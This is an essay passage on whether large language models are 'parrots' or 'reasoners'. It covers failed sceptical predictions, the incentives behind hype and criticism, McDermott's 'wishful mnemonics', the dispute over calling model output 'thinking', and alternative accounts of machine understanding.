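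Underclaiming is sometimes safer than overclaiming, but not always. A doctor who thinks a diagnostic system is worse than it is will check its answers more often. But a bank that wrongly believes a model can't find flaws in its software has no reason to fix them quickly. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, warns that when people overestimate a technology, they may expose the public to harm and restrict what researchers work on. This is a strong reason to demand more evidence before letting a model act unsupervised, but researchers don't have to understate the evidence to do that.

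### Predictions that failed and one that held

Bender and Koller's octopus paper, published in 2020, contains an example of underclaiming that is easy to check. In an appendix, they asked GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to continue the text "Three plus five equals". It did badly, and they argued that no model trained purely on text could solve the problem. The same year the paper came out, OpenAI described GPT-3, which was trained in the same way and got 80% of three-digit sums right. Bender and Koller can still say that GPT-3 hadn't learned what the numbers meant, but they were wrong about what a model trained purely on text could do.

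LeCun made a similar mistake in January 2022. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves the objects on it, because nobody bothers to write that down. By 2023, OpenAI's models could correctly say that the objects would move. They might have learned that example from his interview, which was on the web by then, but they could also handle other objects and surfaces.

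In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his midterm exams, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would reliably get As on them before 2029. GPT-4 came out in March and got an A. Since the old exam might have leaked into its training data, Caplan tried a new one and reported the result in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. One question was about a measure that saves 800,000 years of life but makes everyone's life 1% worse for a year. GPT-4 got full marks for working out that the measure does more harm than good in a population of over 80 million. One exam couldn't settle the bet, but AI had gone from a D to an A in a few months.

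Well-known sceptics aren't the only people who underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts and from people with good forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that its median expert was probably underestimating progress. That conclusion is based on benchmark scores, though, so an expert who underestimated the scores could still have been right about how much reasoning they measure.

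Other sceptical predictions have held. In December 2022, Gary Marcus predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up, would reason unreliably about the physical world and mathematics, and would not be an artificial general intelligence. When OpenAI released GPT-4 three months later, it admitted in the technical report that the model invented facts and made errors in reasoning.

Marcus deserves credit for this, but his prediction was also a safer kind. A single clear success can refute the claim that a model will never do something, whereas a model would have to make almost no mistakes to refute the claim that it will still make them. So predictions of unreliability should hold more often than predictions of impossibility, even if the people making them know equally little about how the models work.

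No one seems to have lost a job or withdrawn a paper because of these failed predictions. The people who make them can defend themselves more easily than Weil could, because they can say they meant the models of the time. Sometimes that is true. But Bender and Koller wrote about any pure language model, and LeCun about a model thousands of versions in the future, so they can't use this excuse.

### Who gains from each claim

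AI companies have a financial reason to claim a lot. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, describes a cycle in which big promises attract investment, which leads to more hype. The sociologist Alex Hanna told the broadcaster that hype works through the fear of missing out. Researchers also want to be first, which can make it rational for them to announce a result before checking it.

Suppose a researcher is 80% sure of a result. Announcing it first would gain her 10 points of prestige if it is right and lose her 5 if it is wrong. A month of checking would catch any error, but there is a 30% chance that a rival would announce the result before she finished, leaving her with nothing. If she announces now, she can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 points. If she checks first, she can expect only 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 = 5.6. Checking would be the better choice only if she lost more than 12 points for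 a false announcement. This calculation leaves out the harm to readers who believe a false result.

But if checking takes an hour and a rival has almost no chance of announcing the result first, checking is worth 8 points and she should do it. The October claim is hard to excuse because checking would have been quick. Weil could have asked Bloom what "open" meant on his website, and a short reply would have been enough.

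Critics gain from their claims too. Bender and Hanna (2025) published a trade book against AI hype in both Britain and the United States. The three MIT students were surprised by how many people welcomed their critique. The money involved is tiny compared with OpenAI's, but a researcher who is famous for one answer has a lot to lose by changing it. Having a stake in a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. OpenAI had strong reasons to want its unit distance proof to be right, and the students enjoyed the attention their critique got, but both the proof and the critique were correct.

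What people stand to gain or lose can bias them earlier, when they decide what a result means. In the invented example, Researchers A and B disagreed because they made different assumptions about how easily a model could pass a test without reasoning. Nobody knew the true figure, so each could choose one that suited them without lying. A researcher whose employer sells the model, or who has written a book arguing that it can't reason, will find some figures more believable than others.

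Changing sides in public can also be painful. Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, wrote in The Economist in June 2022 that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about, citing its confident answers to nonsense questions, such as one about the world record for walking across the English Channel. A year later he said in an interview that he had changed his mind about such systems, and described the collapse of some of his core beliefs as traumatic. He had spent decades arguing that real thought was far too complicated for programs like these, which made the change much harder for him than for someone who had written one sceptical post.

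Trott describes the view that LLMs, by definition, can't understand language. No test result can refute this view, because its supporters must conclude that any test of understanding an LLM passes is a bad test. They may then have to reject tests that we accept for people. Supporters of the opposite view, that a system understands if it behaves as though it does, have to say how many tests are enough, and Trott expects many of their answers to be arbitrary.

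### When each side says the other isn't doing science

In Quanta Magazine's 2026 article, Bubeck said he would put the word "scientific" in "big, big air quotes" when describing the previous summer's critical papers. Kambhampati compared taking a chain of thought at face value to believing the sun goes round the earth. Each has a reasonable complaint. Papers about obsolete models can mislead people about current ones, as Bowman had warned, and a convincing story about how a model works isn't a tested theory. But neither insult helps a reader judge a particular experiment.

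Kambhampati also said that he isn't negative, and only sounds that way "because everybody else is way too positive". This is honest but risky, because if critics sound more negative to offset the hype and enthusiasts sound more positive to offset the critics, readers can't tell what either group thinks. Bubeck would rather discuss what the models can do than why they can do it. That is sensible for someone building a product, but it leaves Kambhampati's question unanswered.

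People on both sides have reason to fear ridicule. Lemoine and Weil were ridiculed, and so were critics whose predictions failed. But it is hard to say how often this fear changes what researchers say. In a 2022 survey, NLP researchers guessed that 47% of their colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. A doubter could therefore have kept quiet after overestimating how many colleagues they would offend. The survey didn't ask whether anyone had done so, and public examples can't show it because they only include people who spoke. The effect of ridicule will remain an unmeasured claim until researchers compare what people say anonymously with what they say under their own names.

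### How to lower the risk

Most of the trouble in these cases came from claims much broader than the evidence. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. Quanta Magazine quotes his advice to call it "G0034" instead and see whether anyone still believed that it understood. The same method works on press releases. Without its exciting words, Weil's post could be rewritten as "GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that Bloom's website listed as open." That was true and quite impressive, and Bloom said that GPT-5's ability to search the literature was already useful. Sceptics can do the same by writing "GPT-2 failed to add three and five" without predicting what future models will do.

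Predictions are more useful when people state them before seeing the results. In 2022, Trott asked both camps to say what would count as evidence for or against understanding. Caplan's bet is a good model because it specified an exam, a grade and a date, and Caplan did the marking. It would have been even better if he had also said what an A would show, because otherwise the loser can still claim that the exam never measured anything important.

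Asking the person most likely to object before announcing a result also helps. OpenAI did this in May 2026 but not in October 2025. The MIT team could have shown 20 of GPT-4's answers to the instructors who wrote the questions, and they would have noticed the incomplete questions immediately.

Opponents can go further and run an experiment together. The psychologist Kiley Hamlin was the first author of the 2007 study in which babies preferred the helpful puppet, and she later helped run the replication in 37 laboratories that found no such preference. Because she took part, nobody could plausibly blame the result on hostile researchers botching her method.

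Working together doesn't guarantee agreement. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and people who were sceptical. After weeks spent on each other's arguments, the typical estimate of the risk was still about 20% among the worried group and about 0.1% among the sceptics. But a prediction about a catastrophe later this century is very hard to test, and many disputes about reasoning are much easier to test.

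The dispute over shuffled alphabets would be a good place to start. Webb and colleagues could join Lewis and Mitchell in testing a current model on the analogies and on counting alone. They would agree beforehand which results would make Webb and colleagues stop blaming the failures on counting, and which would make Lewis and Mitchell accept that the failures said little about analogy.

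## Is "parrot or reasoner" the right choice to offer?

If the two teams ran that experiment together, they would still have to choose words for the result. They could describe a score of 80% as "the model understood the new alphabet" or "the model matched the new pattern", and readers would get opposite impressions. Many of the usual words for what LLMs do imply a judgment about whether they reason, and several groups of researchers think "parrot" and "reasoner" are both bad choices.

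### Names that contain the answer

McDermott gave his advice about "UNDERSTAND" and "G0034" in a 1976 paper, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", which called names like "UNDERSTAND" wishful mnemonics. Programmers name the parts of a program to remember what each part is for, but the names don't change how the program runs. Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes McDermott's charge that a programmer who calls the main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself".

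One of McDermott's examples came from programs that stored facts as links between labelled points. To record that happiness is a state of mind, a programmer linked a point called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* explains that the HAPPINESS point contained only its name. If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the program records only that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". Ireson-Paine reports, in a summary also called *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, that McDermott admitted making the mistakes he was mocking.

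Mitchell extends the complaint to the names of tests. When models beat people on benchmarks with "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in their names, newspapers reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. She also considers the defence that researchers only use human words as shorthand. David Silver, who led the research on Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, said that AlphaGo "thought it would win" only towards the end of one game. Mitchell replies that such shorthand can mislead the public and unconsciously influence experts. But AlphaGo did calculate an estimate of its chance of winning, so Silver's shorthand had a definite meaning, and the risk is greater when nobody can say what a word stands for.

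"Thinking" is often shorthand of the riskier kind. A chatbot may display the message "thought for 40 seconds". McDermott would presumably prefer "generated 2,000 tokens before it began its answer". This description fits everything researchers have measured about the benefits of writing text first, but it doesn't suggest that the model weighed its options. Anyone who believes that it did has to show it. "Chain of thought" was a better name at first, because the steps it described came from people's thinking. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that the term originally meant steps that people wrote into a prompt for the model to follow. Researchers later applied it to text that the model writes.

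The words "parrot" and "autocomplete" presuppose that an LLM doesn't understand anything. A more neutral description is that an LLM is a program that picks each token from a weighted list, using weights it works out from the preceding text. Nobody can tell from this description whether the LLM understands anything, because that depends on how it works out the weights. Calling an LLM a parrot assumes an answer without examining that process. Calling it "just autocomplete" does the same by comparing it to the word suggestions on a phone, although two programs can do the same task in very different ways.

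Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, calls slogans like "stochastic parrots" "folk theories", informal explanations that treat one true feature of LLMs as the whole story. Lin says this phrase became a folk theory only after people detached it from the wider critique it came from. Folk theories also get into official rules. The publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science tell authors that LLMs are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". A journal can require authors to check their references and disclose their use of AI without taking a position on whether LLMs can think this way. A rule that does take a position may need rewriting if it turns out to be wrong about the next model.

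### The dispute over "thinking"

Kambhampati's group objects to the metaphor of "thinking" for the text that comes before an answer, mainly because, in its view, the word has led researchers to look for the wrong things. The group suggests "derivational trace" as a neutral name, whether a person, a search program or an LLM produced the text.

One example is the "aha moment" highlighted in DeepSeek's paper on R1, where the model wrote "aha" as if it had suddenly realised something. Kambhampati and colleagues object that a person says "aha" because something has changed in her mind, whereas the only change for the model is that its text is one token longer. They are right that the word alone is no evidence of a realisation, but there may still have been one, since the model's activations may have changed a great deal just before it wrote "aha". Researchers could check by making the model answer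 early, as Boppana and colleagues did, and seeing whether its answers improve around the word.

Their other example, the length of the text, is more damaging. If the text is thinking, longer text looks like more thinking, and DeepSeek took the growing length of R1's text during training as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Kambhampati's group argues that the training method rewarded length, because it divided the reward for a right answer evenly among the tokens. They also took a small network trained only on complicated mazes and gave it an open grid with no walls, which needs almost no search. The network often wrote extremely long traces, and in many cases ran out of room. We can't infer much about commercial models from such a network, but the result shows that the length of a trace needn't match the difficulty of the problem.

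They recommend that developers stop trying to make this text look human, and that people decide whether to trust an answer by checking it. Developers could then train models to use whatever intermediate steps work best, including strings of numbers that don't correspond to words. But other researchers have publicly asked AI companies to keep the text readable so that people can monitor what models are doing, and it may help with this even if it is unreliable.

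Their own vocabulary sometimes fails McDermott's test too. They write that R1 will "babble" for pages and refer to its "mumblings". A reader who accepts these words has already accepted that the text means nothing, which the experiments were supposed to establish.

The main reply to Kambhampati is that people need everyday vocabulary to predict what a model will do, since nobody can work out an LLM's next sentence by multiplying billions of numbers by hand. A user who reads that Claude "misunderstood the rule about the agents" knows which part of the prompt to rewrite. Reading that "the derivational trace contained an error" is much less helpful. In *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) accepts that we have to apply words like "thinking" and "reasoning" to machines, but sees problems when people read too much into them.

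The defence in her title is the familiar reply that people also report their own reasoning imperfectly. This answers one objection to the words but gives no reason to use them. A faulty fuel gauge also gives imperfect reports, but this doesn't show that the car has beliefs about petrol.

### Understanding as a way to predict

In 2023 Bram van Dijk and colleagues proposed an account of understanding based on this need to predict. We attribute mental states to other people because it lets us predict what they will do while ignoring the complicated machinery underneath. On this account, we may say that an LLM understands something if saying so helps us predict its behavior in the same way.

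John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had already made a similar case for thermostats. If we say that a thermostat "thinks the room is too cold", we can predict that it will turn on the heating. But if we know that the switch closes below 19 degrees, we can also predict when it will do so. The mental description is therefore useful only when we don't have a simple physical one that works at least as well for prediction.

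We can compare the two descriptions of an LLM in the same way. "GPT-3.5 understands what other people believe" predicted its right answers about the popcorn bag labelled "chocolate", but not its mistakes when the bag was transparent. "GPT-3.5 matches familiar stories" predicted both, so it was the better description for those tests. The first description would be better for a model that gets both versions right.

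Van Dijk and colleagues propose a rule for choosing between the parrot and reasoner views once somebody has compared their predictions, but the rule adds no new predictions. Researchers could make the comparison by telling one group of people that a model works through problems step by step and another that it retrieves similar text, then asking both groups to forecast which of 100 new questions it will get right. The researchers would then choose the description that led to more accurate forecasts, at least for questions of that kind.

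The best way to predict the replies of Block's lookup machine would be to treat it as an intelligent person, so van Dijk and colleagues' account would credit it with understanding, even though Block compared its intelligence to a toaster's. Van Dijk and colleagues can reply that no such machine exists, but Block would still say they had confused a useful description with a true one.

### Extrapolation from training data

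*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) makes a claim about how LLMs work as well as about words. It argues that training leaves a model with expectations about what goes with what, that the prompt directs the model to the relevant ones, and that the model then extends them to the case at hand. The paper calls this "context-directed extrapolation".

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues' first example is the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". An LLM answers 12, because the examples show that it should add one to every sum. They say this refutes the idea that LLMs merely produce the most likely next token, since the usual continuation of "8 + 3 =" is 11. But an LLM reads the whole prompt, and 12 may well be the most likely continuation of that. The example refutes a parrot that can only repeat familiar sums, but not one that takes context into account,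 as language models always have. It also has no bearing on whether the model knows what the numbers mean.

A better example uses sequences of random tokens. Suppose token B follows token A somewhere in a long random sequence, and A then appears again at the end. LLMs tend to write B next. A model that could only repeat its training text would fail, because the sequence never appeared there. But later research found that models do worse when the tokens are rare in the training data, whereas a system that had fully learned the rule "write whatever followed last time" should do equally well with any tokens. We would expect this result if a model has a general method but still depends on familiar material.

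This position fits a result that neither blunt label predicts, but Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues already knew about the result when they proposed their view. A prediction about later models is a stricter test. One such test is the experiment in which GPT-5.2 solved ARC puzzles with symbols in place of digits. It did worse than with digits but still solved most of them, as the extrapolation view would lead us to expect. But people also reason better about familiar things, so someone who thinks the model is an imperfect reasoner would expect a drop too. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to show that the drop depends on how rare the material was in the model's training data.

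Another experiment they cite is less useful for telling the views apart, because extrapolation and parroting can both explain the result. GPT-4 solved 35.6% of a set of problems about stacking coloured blocks, while people solved 78%. When the testers replaced phrases like "blue block" with unrelated words or codes but kept the structure the same, GPT-4 solved none without a worked example and 2% with one.

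The position also sets an upper limit on what LLMs can do. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues use a scale from education research that runs from remembering through understanding and applying to creating. They say LLMs reach "understand" but not "apply". A student who understands what a verb is can explain it and recognise verbs in her own language. A linguist who applies the idea can work out which words are verbs in a language nobody has described to her.

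The unit distance proof, which used number theory on an open geometry problem, looks like a clear case of applying. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues, who wrote before the proof, could call it extrapolation from the mathematical literature. They say that a test can detect "apply" only if extrapolation can't explain the success, but they don't say how far extrapolation can reach. If it can reach a proof that surprised specialists, it is hard to think of any success that would meet their condition. "Extrapolation" would then be another name for whatever the model did, and we couldn't use it to predict results.

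They also conclude that LLMs' abilities are predictable and controllable. This doesn't follow, because someone can know that a model extrapolates without knowing which problems it will solve next.

### Kinds and degrees of understanding

Other researchers keep the word "understanding" but deny that it names one thing. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues describe two programs that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. (This Chen is not the co-author of the *Nature* Comment.) LOOK-UP searches a table of real measurements and is right 83% of the time. EQUATION uses the formula d = ½ × g × t², where d is distance, g is the strength of gravity and t is time. It is right only 76% of the time because it ignores air resistance.

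Two scientists who agree on all these facts could still disagree about which program understands falling better. One thinks understanding consists of getting a high score, so she picks LOOK-UP. The other thinks the score is only evidence of understanding, and picks EQUATION because its formula captures how time and distance are related. They disagree about a definition, so running the same test again can't settle the dispute.

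A different test would at least show why the difference might matter. If the table has entries only for whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for a fall of 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres. EQUATION also works for a fall on the Moon if someone changes g from 9.8 to 1.6, and gives 5 metres for the same time. So the two definitions lead people to value different results, and a person who cares about unfamiliar cases has a practical reason to choose EQUATION.

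The framework helps by making people state what they mean, though it doesn't predict any of this by itself. Chen and colleagues also ask people to specify the system, which might be a trained model alone, a model with internet access, or a model and a person working together. Under that approach, GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 belong to two different systems, so both can be correct.

In 2023, Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that LLMs and people may have different kinds of understanding that suit different problems. On this view, LLMs should do better on problems that depend on an enormous amount of recorded knowledge, and people should do better where little is known in advance but there are strong causal mechanisms. Neither "parrot" nor "reasoner" implies this split, since a parrot should fail at unfamiliar problems of both kinds and a general reasoner should manage both.

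For a while the results closely matched Mitchell and Krakauer's prediction. Models did very well at the mathematical olympiad but at first scored almost nothing on the trial-and-error games of ARC-AGI-3. Six months later, Astra scored well over 50% even on the Standard harness. A gap remained, but a difference that shrinks this fast may not reflect two lasting kinds of understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer still deserve credit for making a claim that later results could count against.

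Two works from 2026 instead treat understanding as a matter of degree or domain. *Understanding Large Language Models* argues that many critics make two mistakes. They assume that a simple training objective can only produce simple processing, although evolution selects for little more than survival and reproduction and has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. They also treat abilities as all or nothing, so they take any task on which a model does worse than people as proof that it lacks the ability. The chapter cites Apple's puzzle study as an example, though Shojaee and colleagues drew a more cautious conclusion.

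These are good corrections to bad arguments. But the idea that understanding comes in degrees doesn't predict much, because scores of 0%, 40% and 100% all fit on a continuum. It would predict more if it ranked tasks, so that a model that can do a hard task should also be able to do the easier ones. Early results on beliefs about beliefs don't fit a single ranking very well. The chapter describes how LLMs such as GPT-4 passed a well-known test about what one character thinks another believes, but sometimes failed when researchers reworded it. For those models, familiarity seems to have mattered as well as difficulty.

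Lin credits LLMs with "functional understanding in bounded domains", meaning they can use information appropriately across a range of tasks without humanlike experience. Lin wants researchers to ask which tasks a particular system can do reliably instead of whether an LLM has a mind. Two medical trials show why the particular system matters. In a 2024 trial, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with their usual resources, but doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. In a later trial, the doctors and the AI first assessed each case separately, and the AI then combined their assessments. These doctors scored 82–85%, compared with 75% for those with conventional resources.

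That is useful to a hospital, and calling the model a "parrot" or a "reasoner" would not have led anyone to predict it. But it mainly concerns how people work with a model. Lin's position on what the model understands is closer to a summary of test results than to a theory. Lin doesn't explain what determines the boundaries of the domains, so researchers can only find them by testing one task after another. A theory of why models do well on some tasks and badly on others would make "bounded" much more informative.

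### A technology for using what people know

In 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* that large AI models are best seen as a cultural and social technology, and shouldn't be compared to an individual mind at all. Like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, they said, the models let people use information that others have accumulated. Kambhampati's group draws on earlier work by Gopnik when it suggests that an LLM's "hmm" and "wait a minute" may imitate "cultural routines" in the training text.

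Comparing AI models to social technologies such as markets and bureaucracies fits some of the evidence about new proofs. The unit distance proof, for example, drew on earlier number theory. But the same papers had been in libraries for years without leading to a proof. Something had to select and combine the ideas, and calling the model a technology doesn't tell us whether that process was reasoning. Markets and bureaucracies include people who reason, so a system can be a social technology and still contain reasoning.

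Farrell and colleagues' position is more distinctive when it concerns society. The printing press changed religion and science without understanding what it printed. If LLMs are similar, their largest effects may depend on who controls them and what people write for them to learn from, and much less on whether they reason. This is a real prediction about society, but it doesn't help predict whether a model will solve an unfamiliar puzzle.

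### In defence of blunt labels

The best argument for keeping "parrot" and "reasoner", despite all these alternatives, is that a blunt claim can be clearly wrong. "LLMs only repeat what they have read" implies that no LLM will solve a problem whose solution nobody has written down, and the unit distance proof refutes it. "GPT-3 draws analogies as people do" implies that it should do about as well as people with a shuffled alphabet, which is why Lewis and Mitchell's experiment was worth doing. "LLMs understand some things to some degree" is probably true, but it is compatible with both results, so nobody would have designed either experiment to test it.

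This defence works only if the people who use a label accept what it implies. If someone calls a model a parrot and expects no new proofs from it, but says after one appears that she only meant the model doesn't know what its words refer to, she has replaced a claim that a test can refute with one that it can't. The same goes for someone who calls a model a reasoner and attributes every failure to the prompt.

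A middle position can be just as easy to prove wrong as either extreme if its supporters make specific predictions. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues could predict how many points a model will lose when its puzzles use tokens ten times rarer. Someone who thinks a model understands arithmetic but not social situations could write 20 new questions of each type and predict how many of each the model will get right.
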